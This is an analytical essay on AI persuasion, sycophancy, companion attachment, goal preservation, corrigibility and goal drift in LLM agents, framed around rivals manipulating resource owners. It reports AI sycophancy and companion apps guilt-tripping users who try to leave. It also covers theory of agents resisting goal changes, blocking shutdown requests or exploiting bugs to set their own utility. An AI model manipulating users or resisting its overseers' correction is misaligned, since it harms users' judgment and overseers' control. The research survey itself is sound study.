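Some evidence suggests that people will talk with chatbots for longer than they have to. Participants in the *Levers* study could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they continued for seven on average. Santalucia told NPR that some voters talk to his firm's chatbots for hours. This is weak evidence about the typical person, since survey workers are used to sitting through tedious tasks and the voters who talked for hours must be a small minority. But an assistant that an owner consults every day, or a companion she is fond of, already has her attention.

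A rival may not need a long conversation. In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, and 52% more persuasive with the larger GPT-4.5. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interaction nor tailoring a message to its reader was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The *Levers* result deserves more weight because its sample was far larger. If Argyle and colleagues are right, the attention problem matters less, because a short letter would persuade nearly as well, but conversation would also lose much of its advantage.

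### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people from their experiments again. In the first three experiments, 2,782 people answered the same questions a second time, typically ten months after the conversation. AI had initially moved this group's opinions by 12.9 points, and 1.9 points of that remained, about a seventh, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but AI's advantage held up when they allowed for people who didn't come back.

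Earlier studies followed up sooner and found that more of the effect lasted. In the *Levers* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues reported that slightly more than a third of the change in candidate preference lasted more than a month, but their evidence is less direct. They measured how much of each person's change right after the chat remained later. When they compared people who had talked with opposing chatbots, the remaining difference in candidate preference was too small to distinguish from chance. They had fewer participants by then, which made a small effect hard to detect.

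The effect of a single conversation is modest after a month and faint after ten months. A campaign would involve many conversations, but the researchers didn't measure whether repetition strengthens the effect, only keeps it from fading, or bores people. Vargiu and Nai also point out that people in real political life hear competing messages, whereas participants here heard from one side. Two equally good persuaders might largely cancel each other out. But against a growth maximizer that nobody can persuade, a human-centered coalition could only use persuasion to defend what it has.

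How much an owner is protected by the fading of persuasion's effects depends on what the rival wants. Fading hardly matters if the rival wants a quick sale, but a rival who wants to be named in her will might have to keep returning for years, and each visit would give her friends and advisers another chance to notice the manipulation.

### People who have already made up their minds

Skeptics also point out that people come to a conversation with views they have held for years. The small American effects fit this, since few voters in 2024 probably had much left to learn about Trump. Suspicion can also make people harder to persuade. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, which had ChatGPT argue against misconceptions about economics, found that the model was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased.

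But Lin and colleagues' chatbots moved opponents more than they strengthened existing supporters' views, perhaps partly because supporters had less room to move. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), so a warning is far from complete protection. Knowing more about an issue helped only a little in the 2026 experiments, where AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little and 5.4 among those who knew more.

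Prior attitudes may matter most for things that people care about deeply, but the experiments didn't test this, since participants rated policies. Someone can change her mind about a housing policy because she has learned something about its effects, without any change in what she wants. The persuasiveness of factual claims suggests that much of the attitude change was of this kind, which would make it more like the case of the forged market study than that of the engineer who came to love complexity. The failure of moral reframing doesn't show that final values are hard to change, because that technique fits an argument to values the listener already has. None of these studies tried to make people want something new for its own sake and then checked whether they still wanted it a year later.

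None of these studies tested people who control large resources either. The participants in the 2026 experiments earned about £12 an hour and could give away at most £1. A founder with $10 billion has advisers and good reason to be careful, but she may also be unused to being contradicted, so it's hard to guess whether she would be easier or harder to persuade. She might also have her own AI to check what she reads, which the experiments didn't give participants. The persuaders in the experiments were strangers, while an attacker could use someone she trusts.

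The average shift also doesn't show how often a conversation changes someone's final values. That rate matters because changing an owner's values is the attack that would harm her most, and even a 2% chance of success is worth a lot to a rival. An average shift of 13 points is compatible with nobody giving up a final value, or with one person in fifty doing so. Experiments with several thousand participants could detect a rate of one in fifty, but they would have to ask people what they ultimately want, both before the conversation and long after it.

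## How far habit and attachment move people

An assistant that its owner uses every day has far more time to influence her than the persuaders in those experiments, and it may never need to argue with her. It can flatter her, keep her company, or make decisions for her until she no longer makes them herself.

A rival gains far more when an owner hands over her resources to it than when she just stops using them. Suppose a human-centered coalition holds 99 of 100 equal shares of the world's resources, and a growth maximizer holds the other. The owners of ten of the coalition's shares become so absorbed in AI companions that they neglect everything else, and the remaining players eventually take over those shares in proportion to what they already hold. The growth maximizer ends up with about 1.1% of the total. If the same owners had handed it their shares, it would have 11%. Even 1.1% may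 be too high, since a faithful AI can keep managing a distracted owner's money under her old instructions.

### Training on approval

An AI can become habit-forming without anyone planning it. Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, in which they score a model's responses and adjust the model to produce more like those that score well. If users' approval counts toward the score, the model learns to give answers that people like, including some that do them no good. Someone who asks whether to send an angry letter may prefer to hear that the letter is justified. Scoring a model on how often people come back would reward it as much for creating a habit they wish they could break as for giving good advice.

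OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case where users' approval misled the company. In a chatbot, sycophancy means flattery and excessive agreement. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The new version endorsed people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

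Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it on the strength of the users' response, but changed its mind within days and began restoring the earlier version on April 28. The test that relied on users' approval had failed to catch the problem. It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment.

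Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested the mechanism more directly in *Who's in Charge?* and got a less dramatic result. They used 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over a user's judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and a preference model, which stands in for human raters during training, picked the answer it scored highest. Choosing from more answers made little difference to the share of selected answers that encouraged users to defer. Using a preference model like this to train a chatbot may not make it foster dependence, but it doesn't reliably discourage dependence either.

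### What flattery does to a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in all of these posts, but in 51% of them, on average, the models said the poster was not at fault.

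The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. People who talked with the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they thought its answers were better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Controlling for personality and attitudes toward AI hardly changed the results, which suggests that flattery doesn't work only on gullible people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, as later published in *Science*, reports the same pattern across three experiments with 2,405 people. The experiments measured what people said they intended to do, though, and some who felt wronged may have apologized anyway.

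Flattery seems to affect political views as well. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. They concluded that people's attitudes could become more extreme because they like flattering chatbots and don't notice the flattery. The study had not been peer reviewed when PsyPost reported it.

In all of this work, flattery pushed people further in a direction they had already chosen. That makes it less useful to a rival who wants the foundation's founder to adopt a new goal. It may even protect her, since an owner who grows surer of her views is harder to talk out of them. But a rival could flatter selectively. If the founder has ten ideas for spending her endowment and one suits the rival, the rival's chatbot can call that one brilliant and the others merely interesting. These experiments compared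 flattering chatbots with candid ones, so they don't show how well selective praise would work.

### Apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and their income depends on keeping people engaged. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six popular apps respond when someone tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps replied with emotional manipulation in 37% of cases on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty, and others described grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never used emotional manipulation.

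The researchers tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Those who got a polite goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing, people stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. Curiosity accounted for much of this effect. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after the manipulative replies, but enjoyment did not. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving.

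An extra 82 seconds is a trivial loss. But in a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. So a rival that wants to stay in an owner's life for years would do better to make her curious than to pressure her.

### A month of daily conversation

Attachment takes longer to develop than a 15-minute experiment allows. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted how warm the model was by changing its internal activity. Replies from the warmest versions included jokes, expressions of emotion and claims of personal experiences, while replies from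 the coldest were formal and distant.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, and faster with the warm versions. Much of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. People who had used a warm version were about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future.

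Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something and wanting it. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. They estimated that for every 23 people who talk with a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one, one more will develop this pattern. If those people also discuss their feelings instead of politics, the estimate rises to one in 11. The warm versions had no detectable effect on loneliness or emotional health.

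Most of these measures rely on people's reports of their feelings, so the researchers added a test of behavior. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. That was about twice the rate in a parallel study where people had talked with the AI only once, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. The rate did not differ reliably on average between warm and cold versions of the AI, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one.

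Attachment peaked with a moderately warm version, and the warmest version put people off. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already partway to that level of warmth.

A month with a warm version also increased people's belief that AI can really be conscious by about 5 points. This may matter more than their sadness for the transfer of influence. An owner who thinks her companion can suffer has a reason to spend money on its welfare or provide for it in her will, even if no one lies to her about her investments. The study didn't ask participants to give the AI anything, so this is a guess.

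*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT and OpenAI, found weaker and partly contrary effects. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Emotional dependence started low, averaging 1.45 on a five-point scale after the first week. People spent longer with the expressive voice than with text, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4, but were less dependent than text users for the same amount of use. Those assigned personal topics were also slightly less dependent than those who could talk about anything.

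Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, found that emotional conversations increased people's reliance on the AI. The two results may be compatible, because Kirk and colleagues compared emotional conversations with debates about government policy. People who choose their own topics may well choose personal ones.

The heaviest users in the MIT and OpenAI trial were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot, so it could not measure how a month of use affects people compared with a month of none. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), an earlier study of people who already used companion apps, found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness.

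Kirk and colleagues cite a finding that half of Americans consider themselves addicted to their phones. This addiction is self-reported, not diagnosed, but the finding suggests how common an unwanted habit can become. A phone habit mostly takes up people's time and attention, and the trials of AI companionship give evidence of the same kind of loss. The trials are much better evidence that an owner could become distracted than that she would give her resources to whoever controls the companion.

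### Handing over decisions

An owner who habitually asks an AI what to do brings a rival closer to the owner's resources. Sharma and colleagues looked for this habit in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models classify the conversations and summarize the patterns. They looked for conversations that might lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really theirs, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

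Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

People usually handed over decisions on their own initiative. They asked Claude whether a partner was manipulative or what to write to an ex, and they rarely challenged the answer. Some sent Claude's messages word for word and came back for the next one. These decisions were most commonly about relationships, but careers and money also came up often. A rival that controlled such an assistant could rely on this existing habit and wait to be asked, much as the advisory service in the foundation example waits for the founder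 to approve its list of grants.

Signs of actual harm were rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, people appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or filing documents. In another 0.018%, people had acted on Claude's advice in a way that seemed to go against their own values. Some who had sent messages Claude drafted said things like "it wasn't me." The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret something may never tell the chatbot.

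Sharma and colleagues detected no cases in which someone had actually made a moral judgment at odds with their own values. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because their method depended on people recognizing the harm within the same conversation. Someone whose values have changed may see nothing to complain about, so the study would have missed the retired engineer who came to love complexity.

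In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which people had come to believe something false. Ratings were below average when people had acted against their own values, probably because many already regretted it. A developer that trains on ratings would therefore get some warning about advice that backfires quickly, but little about a false belief that the user still holds.

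These risks also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not say why, though the people who leave ratings may have changed. The classifications are also rough. The AI's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels. Nobody was steering Claude toward a rival's interests, so the study shows that people handed over decisions, but not how an attacker could exploit this.

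### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Some users have tried to protect a system from its own developer. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying subscribers after users objected strongly, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. In January 2026, it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. Users protested again, partly because they found its replacement cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 2026), but this time OpenAI stuck to its plan.

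OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o is close to a natural experiment, because everyone lost the model at once, whether or not they were attached to it. But there is no comparison group, and the evidence comes mostly from people who were upset enough to post about it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found some kind of emotional attachment in 402 of 1,482 posts (27%). Many people had practical complaints, such as having built their work around the model's quirks, and 93 posts combined this kind of dependence with attachment. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and asked to have the earlier model back. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified 11% of about 57,000 posts as being about collective action to keep GPT-4o.

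*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its retirement. The first campaign fits this warning, since people spent their own time and effort on a system's behalf and won it about six more months in ChatGPT. Of all the evidence on habit and attachment, this comes closest to an owner redirecting resources rather than neglecting them.

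The campaign for GPT-4o was still very different from manipulation by a rival. Published accounts give no sign that GPT-4o organized it, and users mostly contributed by speaking out. Some were customers who simply wanted a product that suited them. The flattering update of April 2025 doesn't explain the protests either, because OpenAI had withdrawn it within days and people were defending the version that the company called more balanced.

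The number of people involved is also uncertain. OpenAI said that by January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but it had restored the model only for subscribers, so this figure understates how many people would have used it. Sharma and colleagues cite 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and 0.1% of that could be as many as 800,000 people.

Those users had to persuade a company that didn't share their attachment, and they failed. An owner who is attached to her own AI can keep it running without anyone else's agreement, even if her accountant warns her that it has been steering her money toward a rival.

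## Whether a fixed goal can be changed: the theory

Argument, flattery or companionship can change what the human owners of AI want. A growth maximizer should be harder to sway because of goal preservation, the tendency of a system to protect its current goals. At a conference in March 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems would have this tendency. He later published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

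### Why a chess robot would protect its goal

Omohundro imagined a robot that cares only about winning chess games. Before it acts, it predicts the outcome of each option and picks the one that its utility function scores highest. Rewriting the utility function is one of these options, and the robot scores it by how much chess it expects to play afterward. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro considered an attempt to make the robot care about checkers too. The robot would resist, because it would then play less chess, which its current utility function counts as a loss. The same reasoning applies to an agent that wants paperclips or growth.

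The talk also described how a malicious arsonist's suggestion might manipulate a book-loving agent into wanting to burn books. Because such a change would make the agent destroy what it now values, it has a strong reason to guard its utility function. It also has a reason to look for its own weaknesses. Omohundro's example was someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who could waste a fortune traveling in circles. An AI that can inspect and rewrite itself could remove such flaws before competitors find and profit from them, but the foundation's founder can't search her own brain for the arguments that would work on her.

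Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". The paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), describes them as present unless something explicitly counteracts them, so he expected advanced systems in general to have them, though a particular system might not.

### Bargains, threats and a thumbtack maximizer

Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent might have a utility function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards the agent for replacing that function with the value zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. He thought designers were unlikely to build either kind of agent. He found the third exception, which he credited to Carl Shulman, more interesting. An agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals and show this to its enemies, who will be less likely to attack an agent that really wants to retaliate,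 even if retaliating harms it.

This exception matters more for a growth maximizer because it requires only other agents. He added in a 2013 essay that a very poor system might accept payment to adopt the promotion of a marketer's products as one of its goals. A system that has lost a war might accept new goals that keep part of its old ones, to keep its enemies from destroying it.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argued that an agent can sometimes serve its goal better by changing it than by pretending to, because pretending fails when others can see the goal. If a villain with a device that reads utility functions threatens to destroy everything the agent values unless it adopts a new utility function, pretending won't help. They argued that an AI will usually change its goal only if it cares how others treat it, others can at least partly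 observe the goal, and the change serves the old goal better than keeping it would. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would have little reason to change, but one among many equally strong competitors might give up almost its entire original goal.

A series of such bargains can leave an agent with a goal it would never have accepted at the start. In Miller and colleagues' example, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that values paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their new standard, the extra thumbtacks from working together outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. After two changes that each looked good at the time, the former paperclip maximizer wants to rid the universe of paperclips.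 It could have protected itself by making its first change conditional on never accepting another that was bad for paperclips, but an ally that cares about thumbtacks would then have trusted it less.

### How an agent values its own future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized Omohundro's argument and found when it fails. At each step in their model, the agent chooses an action and the utility function it will have at the next step, then receives an observation from the world. They assumed that the agent can make any change to itself at any time, so that a proof of safety would also cover agents with less control over themselves.

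They used the term "realistic" for an agent that values an action *a*, after a history *h* of past actions and observations, by this formula:

Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γV(h′)]

Here h′ is the history after the action and the observation that follows it, and E is an average over the observations the agent thinks possible. The utility function u gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less. V(h′) is the value of everything after that. To calculate it, the agent assumes that its future self will act on whatever goal it has by then, but scores the results by its current goal.

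Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of itself that it creates will also act optimally by the original utility function. The agent gives every possible observation at least a small probability. If a successor would do worse by the original goal after any of those observations, its expected score is lower than what the agent would get by staying as it is. The agent picks the option with the highest expected score, so it won't create that successor. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

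The researchers concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent foresees how a change will affect its behavior and judges the result by its current utility function. Otherwise, it can lose its goal. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that a growth maximizer scores 0.5 per step while it tries to grow, but 0.1 if it stops. It can replace its goal with one that gives every outcome a perfect score of 1, which would leave it with no reason to grow. These figures are invented, but the three ways of scoring the choice come from the paper.

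| Type of agent | How it judges the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | By its present goal, knowing that its behavior will change | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have at the time | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that its behavior will stay the same | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal because it expects to be perfectly satisfied afterward. Everitt and colleagues illustrated this with a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface and can use it to type a command that sets its utility to 1 forever. It then needs only to stop anyone from changing the setting back. They warned that reinforcement learning creates the same kind of incentive. The ignorant agent has no such incentive, but it is indifferent to whether it keeps its goal, so a rival could get it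 to accept almost any change by offering a trivial reward.

The theorem has limited relevance to manipulation because it covers only changes that the agent makes to itself. Everitt and colleagues noted that they did not consider someone else changing the agent. They also assumed that the agent's observations don't depend on how it has modified itself. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Omohundro's most important exception, the villain who can read utility functions, or any other bargain in which people treat the agent differently because its goal has changed.

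### Small mistakes that grow

Everitt and colleagues' agent also always picks the action it judges best, which no real system will do. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied an agent that sometimes picks an action worse than the best by up to a small amount ε. They found that after t steps, the worst-case loss is roughly ε/γ^(t−1), up to the most the agent could have gained. If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, an agent that could have gained 10 may lose about 1.7 of it by step 50 and all of it by step 67.

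The loss grows this way because the agent discounts the future. Losing all 10 units 66 steps from now counts as a loss of less than 0.01 today, so an agent that tolerates errors of that size might accept a change that leads to disaster. A patient attacker could exploit this by offering changes whose harm comes late. An agent with a γ closer to 1 cares more about the distant future and would lose its goal more slowly.

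By contrast, Tětek and colleagues showed that an agent with slightly inaccurate beliefs that otherwise chooses perfectly doesn't drift further from its goal over time, because it never makes a change that looks bad to it. But by their formula, an error of 0.01 in its beliefs could still make it lose about a sixth of what it might have gained. These are worst cases, and the model leaves out any human who could correct the agent.

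### What counts as growth

A goal can also lose its meaning without anyone editing it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and that understands temperature in terms of how atoms move. The agent then adopts quantum physics, and its new model of the world may not mention atoms. It still has the instruction, but it can't tell which states in the new model satisfy it. De Blanc named this an ontological crisis (an ontology is an agent's account of what exists).

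A growth maximizer could face the same problem. Suppose it counts the computers it runs and believes it has 1,000, then learns that these are virtual machines (programs that each behave like a separate computer) sharing 40 physical servers. If virtual machines count as computers, it can "grow" to 10,000 by dividing the same servers more finely, without gaining any computing power. If only servers count, it has 40 and needs to buy more. The original goal doesn't settle which to count, because whoever wrote it never thought about the difference. A rival would prefer the maximizer to count virtual machines, and might achieve this by supplying the software the maximizer uses to track its hardware.

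De Blanc looked for a systematic way to carry a goal from an old model to a new one. In his example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then discovers that there are five. His method searches for the translation between the two models that makes their predictions match as closely as possible. The best result of ten searches matched the old right-hand end to the new one, so the agent still went to the right-hand end. But the searches found several different solutions, and he called the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. An agent that had to translate "growth" into a much more detailed model of the world might therefore end up with a goal that its designers wouldn't recognize.

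Designers can avoid this problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent observes, since its sensors stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc disliked this solution because a signal is only a stand-in for what the designers care about, and the agent may try to manipulate it. The solution would also help an attacker, because if the agent's goal is to maximize the number on its balance sheet, a false balance sheet can satisfy that goal. The theorem doesn't prevent this, since it covers the agent's utility function and not the observations that go into it.

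### A billion dollars for a mine that doesn't exist

A fixed goal protects what a system values but not what it believes. Suppose a growth maximizer has $10 billion, and a rival uses forged geological surveys and sales records to sell it a nonexistent mine for $1 billion. The maximizer loses 10% of its assets, but its goal hasn't changed. It bought the mine because that looked like the fastest way to grow.

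When it discovers the fraud, it tries to get the money back and checks the next survey more carefully. Even if it recovers nothing, its remaining $9 billion will grow back to $10 billion in about 19 months. After ten years it will have $17.7 billion instead of $19.7 billion, and all of that money will still serve the original goal.

Suppose a human owner has the same $10 billion and the same returns, and a rival persuades her to value growth for its own sake. She gives nothing away, so after ten years she has $19.7 billion, which is $2 billion more than the maximizer. But none of that money serves what she used to care about, and she doesn't want to change back. A rival would have to deceive the maximizer many times to do as much damage by fraud. If each fraud took a tenth of what was left, 22 frauds would take about 90% of its money, and the maximizer could learn from each one.

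If the rival had sold the human owner the same imaginary mine, she would have recovered just as the maximizer did. The maximizer's advantage is therefore limited to attacks on values. Resistance to deception depends on how well each side checks evidence, and a human owner with a capable AI may check it as well as the maximizer does.

Some attacks on beliefs may work better on a maximizer than on a person. Miller and colleagues discussed "Pascal's mugging", in which someone makes an absurdly large threat that is almost certainly empty. Suppose a stranger threatens to destroy $10 billion trillion of future growth unless the maximizer hands over $1 billion. If the maximizer thinks there is one chance in a trillion that the threat is real, its expected loss from refusing is $10 billion, so it pays. Most people would refuse. An agent whose utility has an upper limit, as in Everitt and colleagues'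 model, would give almost no weight to such a small chance, but the utility of an agent that wants unlimited growth has no such limit. One defense that Miller and colleagues suggested is for the AI to change its utility function so that it ignores such threats, but the maximizer would then be giving up part of its goal to protect its money.

A rival could also use false beliefs to change a maximizer's values. Instead of building an overwhelming army, it could forge convincing evidence of one. A maximizer that believes the army will destroy it unless it accepts a new goal may accept. Discovering the forgery later may not help, because by then the maximizer judges everything by the new goal and has the same reason to protect it as it had to protect the old one. In this case, the maximizer is no better off than the engineer who came to love complexity.

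### Who can edit the goal

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) lists three reasons designers may later want to change an AI's goal: they may have specified the wrong one, the AI may have learned something other than what they specified, or they may come to want something else. A goal is "corrigible" if it gives the AI no incentive to avoid changes that arrive through designated channels. Realistic agents don't have corrigible goals, and Everitt and colleagues listed as a drawback that these agents would resist their designers' attempts to correct a badly written goal.

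Hudson proposed a way to make nearly any goal corrigible. The AI can refuse updates without penalty, so it has no reason to block them in other ways. Its reward for each action is what it would expect to achieve under the original goal *if it refused all updates*, plus a small bonus for accepting them. In one of Hudson's examples, an AI has to cross a tile where it may receive a request to shut down, and it could first take a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. With the new reward, the detour only wastes time, so the AI heads straight for its target and shuts down if asked.

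If a company gives its growth maximizer a corrigible goal of this kind, a rival can leave the AI alone and persuade whoever controls the designated channel. The AI won't do much to stop this, because it calculates its reward as if no update will ever take effect, so any effort to protect its owner's judgment would count as waste. Hudson suggested that designers could write a duty to keep people well informed into the underlying goal, but a system with that duty would no longer be a pure growth maximizer.

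A different problem arises when a maximizer resists correction but a human can edit its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that if the people who enforce an agent's goal obstruct the agent, it has an incentive to shape their behavior as it would any other part of its environment. The owner would then face manipulation from her own system as well as from rivals.

The company could remove the channel for editing the goal. A rival would then have no one to persuade, but any mistake in the goal would be permanent. If the designers had told the system to maximize its number of computers, it might keep dividing its 40 servers forever to raise the count. Human owners could also protect themselves by locking in their present values, but this would make their present mistakes permanent as well.

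A growth maximizer is therefore immune to attacks on its values only under demanding conditions. It has to foresee how a change would affect its behavior, judge the result by its present goal, and avoid small mistakes in its choices that can add up. Its goal has to keep its meaning as the maximizer's understanding of the world improves. Nobody else can have the power to rewrite that goal, whether by permission or by breaking in. The maximizer also has to be strong enough, or secretive enough about its goal, that others can't bargain or threaten it into a change. Experiments are needed to find out whether present AI systems come close to meeting these conditions.

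A maximizer that holds 1% of the world's resources probably fails the test of strength. A coalition with the other 99% could credibly threaten to destroy the maximizer, even though Carlsmith thought that others would have nothing to offer a locust in a bargain. By the maximizer's own standard, adopting a goal that gave half the weight to growth would be better than being destroyed. But faking the change would be better still, so the coalition would have to verify that the goal had really changed.

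## Whether present AI systems can be talked out of their goals

No AI system in use today has the kind of protected utility function that Everitt and colleagues' theorem describes. Most AI agents are language models, which get their goals from two sources. Developers train the model to have general values, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, and whoever deploys it writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that it reads before starting work. The agent reads these instructions as text, just as it reads emails, web pages and messages from other agents. A rival who can't edit the instructions may still be able to write something that makes the agent stop following them.

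### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set the agent's goal as either maximizing profits or minimizing the emissions of the companies it invested in, and the available stocks forced it to choose between the two. News articles and emails then pushed the agent toward the other goal, though none contained a direct instruction to switch.

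Drift here means the drop in the share of its budget that the agent spent on the right stocks for its goal, compared with runs in which nobody applied pressure. When the system prompt only stated the profit goal, that share fell by 51 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most. When the assigned goal was to cut emissions, the share fell by 25 to 37 points. The profit-seeking agent is the closest thing in these experiments to a growth maximizer, and emails about pollution were enough to draw it away from that goal. But a reminder that profit was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions nearly eliminated the drift.

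The reminder worked less well in a harder test, in which the agent's real goal was to cut emissions but it first had to make money, then switch back once the fund reached a certain size. After only 16 quarters of making money, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from its real goal. When the test also included pressure from emails and news, GPT-4o mini usually ended up describing its goal as something close to profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, although in the hardest runs it failed to sell some of the wrong stocks it already held.

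An agent that pursues money as a means may keep pursuing it as if it were the goal. Drift can therefore turn an agent toward growth as well as away from it, and a human-centered coalition could end up with growth-seeking systems of its own even if no one attacks it.

Arike and colleagues traced most of the drift to pattern-matching, the tendency of language models to continue whatever pattern fills their input. Filling the record with meaningless text of the same length caused little drift, but replacing the agent's own earlier replies with gibberish caused more, and the effect grew with the number of replaced replies. The researchers called this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

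If they are right, some of the agents that kept to their goals may not have been protecting them either. An agent that has bought profitable stocks for 20 quarters can keep acting on its goal just by repeating its past choices.

### Taking over from a weaker agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the same simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used a simpler measure of drift:

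drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T

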